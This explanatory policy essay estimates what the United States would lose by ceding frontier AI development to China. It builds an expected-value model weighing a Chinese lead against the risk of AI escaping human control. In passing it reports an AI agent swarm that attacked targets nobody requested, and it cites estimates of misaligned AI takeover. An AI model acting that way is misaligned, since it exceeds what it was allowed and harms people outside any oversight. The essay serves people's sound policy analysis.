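# Estimating what the United States would lose, or gain, by ceding the race for transformative AI to China

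## What ceding the race would mean, and what it is compared with

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. American politicians and executives commonly call this a race that the United States must not lose. Many of the people who build the systems also fear that AI could become dangerous to everyone, whichever country builds it, and want to go slower. These two worries raise the question of how much worse or better off the United States would be if it withdrew and China led. No accepted estimate exists, partly because "ceding the race" can refer to several different policies, and people who argue about the losses often mean losses to different groups.

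### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and on power is comparable to or larger than that of the Industrial Revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all economically and militarily relevant cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in virtually all domains. AGI may not be transformative at first, because a company could run it in its data centers for some time before factories, hospitals and armies changed very much.

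Frontier development means making AI models more capable than any that exist. A country could give that up and still sell, adapt and use the models it has. Some of the companies doing this work expect transformative AI soon. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, expects it to arrive by 2028 and describes it as a "country of geniuses in a data center".

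Because the outcome is uncertain, an estimate has to use expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A hypothetical policy with a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 50 has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4. If the chance of the loss rises to 20%, the expected value falls to 8 − 10 = −2. A modest change in the probability of a disaster can therefore make a policy harmful in expectation even if it would usually turn out well, and people who disagree about AI often assign probabilities that differ by that much.

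### Policies that could go by the name of ceding

In the most drastic version of ceding the race, American companies permanently stop training stronger models, the research teams disperse, and the country gives up any practical means of starting again.

A reversible halt keeps the staff, chips and data centers in place so that the government can order a restart. The United States loses less from a reversible halt than from a permanent one if it can see a threatening Chinese advance coming and catch up in time. If it can't do both, the option to restart is worth little.

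In a slowdown, American companies keep developing stronger models, but more slowly. The most prominent recent proposal is Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives two reasons for alarm: AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked it to attack. He thinks spending an extra year or two on safety work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He calls this "pacing" and says it does not mean halting. Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine to the back of the car.

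The United States would cede nothing by slowing down less than its lead, and Amodei sets that as his limit. As Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, summarizes the condition in *The Race to What?* (2026), democracies can slow down only by the amount of their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). There might be more room to slow down than the current lead suggests. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. *America First* also raises the possibility that coordination among American labs could slow the frontier and still preserve their lead, but labels it speculation.

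Another policy would be for the United States to follow closely behind, letting Chinese companies do the frontier work and then buying or copying the results. China's record suggests that following can work well. Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier because of their talent, gaps in American chip export controls, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. But an American follower could not count on the same opportunities. Anthropic also reports that Chinese labs seem to be moving from open release to keeping their best models proprietary, and the American military would have obvious reasons to distrust a model bought from its main rival.

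The United States could do all of these things alone. A mutual halt, in which both countries stop under a treaty, differs because neither side would gain the lead that makes ceding harmful. Some of the recent calls for restraint are for mutual restraint. The think tank IFP notes that the more than 1,300 AI company employees who called for pacing in July 2026 wanted it to come through international coordination, and recommends that Washington use its talks with Beijing to prepare ways of verifying a deal. Such a deal faces considerable obstacles. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes the science of verification as nascent and reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Singer thinks that position may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

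In the main case for this calculation, ceding means a one-sided halt: the United States chooses to stop frontier development while China remains free to continue. Neither side of the public argument recommends this. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Bauschard, a critic of Amodei, thinks it would be reckless to abandon AI development and hope that every adversary follows. But people invoke the one-sided halt when they argue against milder restraint, so its consequences matter even to those who would never choose it.

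### Whose cost, and compared with what

A Chinese lead could make Americans richer and the American government weaker. Suppose Chinese systems discovered cheap treatments for common cancers and Chinese firms sold them everywhere. American patients would live longer, and Washington would have less influence over countries that depended on Chinese technology. Whether that counts as a loss depends on whether the estimate measures the income and safety of Americans, the power of the US government, or the welfare of humanity.

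People switch between these without noticing. David Sacks, as White House AI czar, defined winning as 80 percent of the world using the American "tech stack", the chips, data centers and models on which AI services run. This measures market share and national influence. Influence helps a government protect its citizens, so the definition bears on Americans' safety, but nobody could use it to work out what an American household would gain or lose.

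An American company's lead would not necessarily benefit Americans, either. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei himself wrote in January 2026 that, after authoritarian governments, "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", because they control data centers and frontier models and have daily contact with vast numbers of users. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a post expressing a similar fear by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who wants frontier AI to be open and cheap for everyone and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply it. Liu works for a competitor, but Americans also have reason to worry about a few firms holding most of the resources.

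Counting all of humanity also changes the estimate because much of the case against a Chinese lead concerns people who are not American. Anthropic stresses that authoritarian rule has always needed human enforcers, and that powerful AI could remove this limit and allow automated repression on a far greater scale. Chinese citizens would be most exposed, followed by the citizens of countries whose rulers import the tools. An estimate for humanity would count their suffering in full, while an estimate for Americans would count it only to the extent that it reaches Americans or that Americans care about it. People usually ask what the United States would lose, so the natural measure is the income and safety of Americans, with government power counted as a means to both.

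The estimated loss depends about as much on the policy that ceding is compared with. The sensible baseline is staying in the race, where the United States continues frontier development roughly as it does now, accepts the dangers of competing, and may or may not still be ahead when it matters. Anthropic describes two futures for 2028 in which America keeps building. In one, tighter export controls and action against distillation secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, Washington leaves the gaps in both areas open, and China is competitive near the frontier or even overtakes the United States. The loss from the same decision to cede looks far larger when compared with the first future than with the second.

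Staying in the race also carries risks that ceding might avoid. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, a research group, that Beijing might move against Taiwan or attack American interests if it believed American companies were nearing AGI. If an estimate attributes every danger from China to ceding and assumes that continued competition carries no risk, its answer is decided in advance.

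### The claim that losing would be ruinous

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In June he had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Asked on September 13 whether the industry should slow down, President Donald Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The view crosses party lines. Lawfare quotes the Democratic Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, as saying that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere".

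These statements are about how much is at stake, with hardly any explanation of why. Amodei, who agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", does give reasons in a passage that Bauschard quotes. He argues that CCP-associated projects will run alignment risks (the risks of AI pursuing aims its builders did not intend) that American companies are carefully preventing. He adds that even if those projects avoid such failures, they will be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

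Bauschard replies that this is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what China would lead in, by how much, and for how long. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. A high benchmark score also doesn't provide the minerals, components, factories, trained engineers and supply lines that drones need. The important gap, in his view, would be a specific one that changes what one side can do to the other, for example by letting China launch cyberattacks on American weapons and infrastructure that American systems could neither detect nor counter.

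He also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control and then assuming that Chinese AI will keep obeying the state. This seems unfair to the passage he quotes, where Amodei puts the alignment danger first and turns to military domination only for the case where China avoids it. Amodei's argument is weaker where it draws a contrast with careful American companies. The agent swarm in his essay came from an incident at OpenAI, and he concedes that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

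Bauschard's main charge against the essay is right, but Anthropic makes a fuller argument, with an example of the kind of gap he asks for. Its Mythos Preview model can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the CCP would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. Anthropic adds that frontier AI will speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, so a lead would widen. Bauschard's point about factories and minerals is a strong objection to the idea of quick domination by drones, but a much weaker one to the threat of a software attack.

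It is harder to say how long such a lead would last. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that talk of a decisive advantage assumes the winner takes all, when models are becoming commodities. It cites 2025 usage data from Cursor, a coding tool, in which the top model changed nearly every month. That is decent evidence about a market with many competitors at the frontier, but weaker evidence about a world in which the American ones have stopped competing.

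The people who make the ruinous-loss claim often stand to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Chinese critics make the same complaint about Amodei. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, and that China's commerce ministry saw Amodei's essay as a bid for "technological hegemony". Beijing has interests too, and none of this shows that the claim is false, but it is a reason to ask for the missing steps in the argument.

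Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND complicate the picture further. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races:

- to innovate, which is the race for AGI
- to integrate AI into national security organizations
- to integrate AI into the economy while managing the disruption
- to shape the global AI technology ecosystem
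- to the bottom on safety, which both countries should want to avoid

Kahl and Mitre judge that the United States is narrowly ahead in the race to innovate but in a far more precarious position in the other races, and they doubt that being first to the frontier will prove decisive. Anthropic, whose paper lists four fronts, agrees that better adoption could outweigh having less intelligent models, but still ranks model intelligence first because capability drives adoption and sales abroad. The disagreement matters for ceding because a one-sided halt would directly take the United States out of only the race to innovate. American hospitals, factories and armed forces could keep using existing models, perhaps for years, before the lack of newer ones put them at a disadvantage. Ceding would forfeit less than the slogans suggest if Kahl and Mitre are right, but if Anthropic is right, the other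 American positions would erode as the models age.

### The inputs an estimate needs

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that the argument for racing conceals several premises, starting with the premise that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. To put a figure on ceding, someone has to bring such premises into the open and attach a number to each:

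1. How long China would take to build transformative AI without American competition, and the chance that the United States would be ahead at the decisive stage if it stayed in.
2. The chance that a Chinese lead becomes decisive, whether economically or militarily.
3. The income Americans would lose by coming second, after allowing for what reaches them anyway through trade and copying.
4. The chance of a great-power war over AI if the United States cedes, and the chance if it stays in.
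5. The value to Americans of a Chinese-led outcome relative to an American-led one, both when China's lead is decisive and when it is not.
6. The chance, under each policy, of loss of control: AI systems escaping lasting human direction, with ruinous results for every country.

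## The calculation in its simplest form

These inputs combine into one short equation if every outcome has a value on a common scale. If people keep control of AI, an American-led outcome counts as 1 and a Chinese-led outcome counts as b. Loss of control counts as 0. Someone who sets b at 0.7 would be indifferent between a Chinese-led outcome for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of an American-led outcome and a 30% chance of loss of control. Anything Americans lose by coming second, including income, lowers b, so income has no separate symbol. China's speed has no symbol either, but it affects both the chance that the United States leads and the chance that a Chinese lead becomes decisive.

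### Building the equation

If the United States stays in the race, people lose control of AI with probability r_S, and that outcome adds nothing to the total. Otherwise the United States leads with probability q, which is worth 1, or China leads with probability 1 − q, which is worth b:

Value of staying in = (1 − r_S)(q + (1 − q)b)

If the United States cedes, it has no chance of leading, so China leads unless people lose control:

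Value of ceding = (1 − r_C)b

The cost of ceding is the difference:

Cost of ceding = (1 − r_S)(q + (1 − q)b) − (1 − r_C)b

A negative cost would mean Americans are better off ceding the race. The term b applies only when people have kept control of AI, so the equation excludes cases where AI is both out of control and obedient to the Chinese state.

A Chinese lead could mean anything from somewhat better products to domination, so b is itself an average. With probability d the lead becomes decisive, and the outcome is worth b_D to Americans. Otherwise it is worth b_N:

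b = d·b_D + (1 − d)·b_N

Using the same b on both sides of the comparison is a simplification that probably makes ceding look better than it is, because a Chinese lead seems more likely to become decisive if the Americans have stopped than if they are a few months behind and still trying.

Including the risk of a great-power war means multiplying the value of staying in by (1 − w_S) and the value of ceding by (1 − w_C). This counts war as a total loss, like loss of control, which is too harsh for a war that most Americans would survive. A rough correction is to reduce w in proportion to the damage. If a war would destroy half of what Americans value, for instance, a 10% chance of war counts as 5%. The example below leaves war out.

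### A worked example

To illustrate the equation, let d = 0.3, b_D = 0.2 and b_N = 0.95. A decisive Chinese lead would then be terrible for Americans, and an indecisive one would be only a little worse than an American lead. The average is b = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.725.

Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of leading if it stays in (q = 0.8), and ceding halves the chance of loss of control, from r_S = 0.2 to r_C = 0.1. Staying in is worth 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.725) = 0.756. Ceding is worth 0.9 × 0.725 = 0.653. Ceding therefore lowers the expected value by about 0.10, a tenth of the difference in value between loss of control and an American-led outcome.

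The same inputs give these chances for each outcome:

| Outcome | Value | Chance if staying in | Chance if ceding |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States leads | 1 | 64% | 0% |
| China leads, not decisively | 0.95 | 11.2% | 63% |
| China leads decisively | 0.2 | 4.8% | 27% |
| Loss of control | 0 | 20% | 10% |

Rearranging the equation separates the two considerations that pull against each other:

Cost of ceding = q(1 − r_S)(1 − b) − (r_S − r_C)b

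The term before the minus sign, 0.176 in the example, is what Americans lose by giving up their chance to lead. The term after it, 0.0725, is what they gain from the lower risk of losing control. Most public argument about the race covers only one of these terms.

The result is sensitive to the simplification about b. If China had a 50% chance of a decisive lead when unopposed, but only 30% when facing American competition, ceding would be worth about 0.52 and the loss from ceding would rise from 0.10 to 0.24. The risk of war could shift the result toward ceding. If ceding removed all danger of war, the two policies would have equal value when staying in the race carried about a 14% chance of a war as bad as loss of control.

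### How much safer ceding has to be

If ceding does not change the risk, the safety term is zero and the United States loses q(1 − r_S)(1 − b). This loss is positive whenever b is below 1, provided the United States had some chance of leading and loss of control was not certain. So if Americans would be even slightly worse off under a Chinese lead, ceding can benefit the United States only if it reduces the risk.

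Setting the two values equal gives the size of the reduction. Ceding pays only if

r_C < 1 − (1 − r_S)(q + (1 − q)b)/b

With r_S = 0.2 and the other numbers as before, the right-hand side is about −0.04. A probability can't be negative, so ceding is worse no matter how much it reduces the risk. Even a perfectly safe Chinese-led outcome is worth only 0.725, compared with 0.756 for staying in. With r_S = 0.4, the right-hand side is about 0.22, so ceding is better if it cuts the risk nearly in half. When r_S is below about 0.23, the risk of staying in is too small for removing it to make up for the lost lead.

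Published estimates of the risk fall on both sides of that line. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of racing AI labs, lists several: surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%, the forecasting group Samotsvety put misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and the AI Futures Project's example of development at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe. These estimates answer somewhat different questions, but each can be put into the formula. At 5 or 10%, the United States loses by ceding, however much ceding reduces the risk. At 25%, ceding comes out ahead only if it brings the risk below about 2%, which is hard to imagine while China is still building. At 75%, it only has to bring the risk below about 67%.

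### What the scale hides

The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every value, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, never changes which policy comes out ahead. But once those two values are fixed, every judgment about how bad a Chinese lead is compared with a catastrophe has to be expressed in b.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used the same scale in an early model of an AI race. A team gets 1 for building a successful AI, 0 for an AI disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the "enmity" between teams. So b is 1 − e, and the worked example has an enmity of 0.275. They note that enmity could exceed 1 if teams hated each other so much that they preferred a disaster to a rival's success. b would then be negative.

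Much of the later work puts b very low. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets the payoff for coming second at approximately zero, arguing that the first country to reach AGI would dominate everything. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also give losing the race a value of 0, the same as catastrophe, but concede that this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. The concession matters because at b = 0 ceding is worth nothing however safe it is, which settles the question before risk is considered.

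*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's paper on agreements to pause AI, has the closest published payoffs to those in this equation. It gives a country 1 for surviving and another 4 for full strategic control, so b, the value of surviving under a rival's control, is 1/5, or 0.2. In Gan's illustration, two racing countries share control equally and face a 40% chance of catastrophe. If one waits while its rival advances, the chance is 20%, but the rival gets full control. On the scale used here, racing is then worth 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.36 and waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, a difference of 0.20. Gan also subtracts the cost of development, which the equation above omits, and this reduces the difference to 0.08. These results depend on the values given to survival and control, and Gan says plainly that no evidence guides those values.

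Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, set up the scale differently. A safe win counts as 1, a safe loss as 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and loss of control as −C, where C can be larger than 1. Adding C to everything and dividing by 1 + C turns this into the scale used here:

b = (1 − W + C)/(1 + C)

With a winner's advantage of 0.5, b is 0.5 if C is 0, 0.75 if C is 1, and 0.95 if C is 9. It rises because the same Chinese-led outcome looks better when compared with a worse catastrophe. In the worked example, the loss from ceding falls to zero when b reaches about 0.86, which corresponds to a C of about 2.7. Two people could agree on every probability, and on how much better winning is than losing, and still disagree about ceding because one thinks extinction is three times as bad as the other does.

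The value of b depends partly on whether future generations count. Someone who counts the people who would never be born will think loss of control far worse than someone who counts only the living. Because catastrophe stays at 0 either way, the person who counts future generations should set b closer to 1, unless a Chinese lead would also spoil the distant future. Anyone who sets b without considering future generations is still assuming an answer about how much they count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) shows how much that answer matters. Counting only people now alive, Bostrom finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He is asking when to build it rather than who should, but on his view any delay in medical advances caused by ceding would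 count heavily.

### Why dollars fit only part of the question

Economists would normally express a loss in money. That works for lost exports or wages, where the loss is modest and the people affected are still alive to be compensated, but it works badly when the outcomes include enormous wealth and mass death.

Extra money matters less to people as they get richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. He sets the value of being dead at 0, which he calls "a free normalization", and values a year of life by its consumption, using a parameter γ for how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. With γ = 2, a year at today's average American consumption is worth 6 units, and a year of infinite consumption is worth only 7.

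His function can give a rough value for b. Suppose, for illustration, that an American lead made Americans ten times richer and a Chinese lead made them five times richer. Their income would then be half as high under a Chinese lead. With γ = 2, a year of their lives would be worth 6.8 units instead of 6.9, so b would be about 0.99. With γ = 1, where the value of extra consumption falls more slowly, b would be about 0.92. This counts only income, not freedom or physical safety, but it suggests that a very low b has to come from something other than lower income.

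In Jones's model with γ = 2, a society should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% in exchange for growth of 10% a year. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%. Jones explains that diminishing returns to consumption don't apply to lower mortality because it is "in the same units" as extinction risk. For Americans in a Chinese-led world, access to the new medicines could therefore matter more than a large share of the profits.

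To put a price on a risk of death, government economists use the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks. US Coast Guard guidance explains that a value of $13.2 million means people will pay, for example, $132 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, not that a particular person's life is worth $13.2 million. If 100,000 people each pay $132, they spend $13.2 million together and can expect to prevent one death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now comes with an updated figure of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

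In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies the method to AI and values a life at a round $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth 1% of that, or $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The sum is large, but it protects perhaps 40 years of remaining life and could be spread over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives.

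The same arithmetic breaks down for ceding. In the worked example, ceding lowers the chance of loss of control by ten percentage points. If loss of control would kill everyone, the current official value of a statistical life makes that reduction worth $1.42 million to each American, or nearly 17 years of GDP per person, which few people could pay. The official value is based on what people give up to avoid tiny risks, and they find it harder to part with each further dollar as payments cut into the money they need to live on. Loss of control could also leave people alive but permanently powerless, and the value of a statistical life does not measure that harm.

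Jones gets around the affordability problem by asking what share of its income a society should spend on safety when it must live on the rest. His baseline is a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which could be removed by spending. He assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Doubling the risk to 2% raises the figure to only 23.2%, because each further dollar is a greater sacrifice and reduces the risk by less. Giving weight to one future generation, the size of the present population, raises the baseline figure to 29.5%. But the recommended spending is large even without counting future generations, and Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

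These figures concern spending money on safety while AI development continues. Ceding the race would mean seeking safety partly by giving up national power, which has no market price. Dollars are therefore a reasonable unit for the income part of b, but a poor one for the whole equation.

### Correlated inputs and misleading averages

The equation multiplies the probabilities as if they were independent, but they are correlated. Jones observes that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the same world where it raises living standards enormously. Similarly, a system powerful enough to give China a decisive lead would also be harder to control.

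A simple test is to split the worked example into two equally likely worlds. In the powerful-AI world, d is 0.6, r_S is 0.4 and r_C is 0.2. In the tame-AI world, all three are 0. Their averages match the original values, but the loss from ceding is 0.14 in the powerful-AI world and 0.04 in the tame one, which averages 0.09 instead of 0.10. The correction is small here but could be larger with other numbers. The more serious dependence is probably between q and r_S. American companies could raise their chance of leading by cutting back on safety work, so a high q and a low r_S may not be achievable together.

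An expected value also hides the extremes, because a figure like 0.756 is an average of the possible outcomes, not the value of any one of them. In the table of outcomes above, ceding halves the chance of loss of control, from 20% to 10%, so someone who wants above all to avoid that would cede. But ceding also raises the combined chance of loss of control or a decisive Chinese lead from about 25% to 37%, so someone equally determined to avoid both would stay in the race. These two people can accept every number in the example and still disagree. Jones points out that his method treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each individual faces the same odds. Many people think extinction is worse and would put more weight on avoiding it than the equation does.

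Averaging over uncertain inputs can mislead in the same way. When Jones ran his spending model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. But in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was too small or money did too little to reduce it.

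## How long China would take to build transformative AI without American competition

The worked example gave the United States an 80% chance of leading if it stays in the race (q = 0.8). That figure depends on how far ahead American companies are now and whether their lead would last until AI becomes transformative. The effects of a withdrawal also depend on how long it would delay transformative AI. Chinese companies have made much of their progress by following American ones, and most discussions of the race leave out what would happen to Chinese progress if there were no one to follow.

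### The gap between public models

The usual way to measure lead time is to count the days between a new model from the follower and the leader's first model that did equally well on the same tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of them is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On December 3, 2026, it was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had earlier reached the same score of 337 on an index that combines many tests. The best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

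The size of the gap depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Customers could use the model over the internet before they could download it. Willison was trying it out on October 23 (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), and counting from that date cuts the gap to 52 days. The earlier date is better for judging what a Chinese company can build.

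Other tests put China further back. On an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months.

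CAISI's method explains much of that difference. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, as if the models were students taking an exam. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that DeepSeek could not have practiced on. On competition mathematics, where good public practice material is plentiful, DeepSeek V4 scored within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On CAISI's combined scale, if DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance. CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, but private tests chosen in advance are better evidence than tests a developer picked for its own announcement.

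The gap also looks wider in cybersecurity. In an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute tested slightly older Chinese models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reported a somewhat smaller gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

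A joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) illustrates such a gap in practice. In a simulated attack on a company network, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The best American models turned about 20 of them into the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 did this with none of them. However, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, so a model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous.

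These measurements suggest a public gap of about three to eight months. The lower figures come from broad public tests, and the higher ones from private tests and measurements of hacking ability.

### Models the public can't see

Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A company can use a new model for its own research while it is still testing it for release, and during that time the model counts for nothing in a public comparison. If American companies typically held a model for four months before release and Chinese companies for one, a public gap of three months would really be six. (Those holding times are only an illustration.)

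Public comparisons understate the American lead only if American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do. Chinese companies also hold models back, and increasingly keep their best ones proprietary. But American companies have more computing power to run large unreleased models internally, and more reason to be careful with models that are good at hacking. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners.

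The private part of the lead probably matters more every month, because AI now does a good deal of AI research. The best public evidence on this comes from METR, an independent AI evaluator that had unusual access to Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can't use the redacted evidence to measure the lead, but the redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks it knows useful things its rivals don't.

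### What a few months are worth

METR also offers a way of turning months into capability. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A lead of m months is then a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in task length:

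| Lead | Factor in task length | Follower's horizon if the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 8 months | 4.7 | 6 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 24 months | about 100 | 16 minutes |

Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so a model six months behind would reach roughly eight hours, or one working day.

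The factors are more reliable than the horizons in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis accounting for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Applying the conversion to ordinary work raises a bigger problem. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs real work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a test with a checkable answer, so a factor of 3.2 in task length doesn't make a model 3.2 times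 as useful to an economy or an army. The extra length may matter hugely if it lets a model finish a cyberattack unaided, and very little if neither model can do the job.

### Chips and the cost of safety rules

China's main handicap is compute, the supply of advanced chips for training and running AI models. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Part of this gap is due to export controls, the American rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. China's own chip industry is far from making up the difference. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Chinese chipmakers lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits,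 and they can't yet make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities.

The chip shortage affects Chinese companies' ordinary business. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the model's weights lets other organizations run it on their own machines, which partly makes up for the lack of chips.

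China also gets around the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which is legal because the controls cover selling chips but not renting them remotely.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses the compute gap to argue that safety rules would not give China the lead. He starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute, which he equates to a lead of one to two years. He estimates that testing a model for dangerous abilities might cost $25 million, or about 0.1% of the cost of a large future training run. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would make the true burden about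 ten times that, or 1%. He adds another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits. Raising the cost of training by 2% would reduce the tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold.

If a factor of 10 is worth 12 to 24 months, a factor of 1.02 is worth only three to six days. Alexander also considers that his estimate might be too low by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such burdens. Together, these would double the cost of training, and the United States would lose about four to seven months by the same conversion.

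Selling chips to China would shorten the American lead much more than safety rules, which reduce it by days. Alexander cites IFP's projections for computing power added in 2026. The United States adds 31 times as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling, and only about twice as much with generous legal exports. A two-to-one advantage equals a lead of four to seven months by his conversion, so the exports would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months.

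The arithmetic is sound for the rules he has in mind, which mostly require companies to test and disclose, but not for rules that make companies wait. A mandatory three-month review before each training run would cost little money, but it could shorten the lead by three months each time if companies can't do useful work in the meantime. The arithmetic also doesn't apply to ceding, because American companies would then stop using their chips for frontier training altogether.

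### Two versions of 2028

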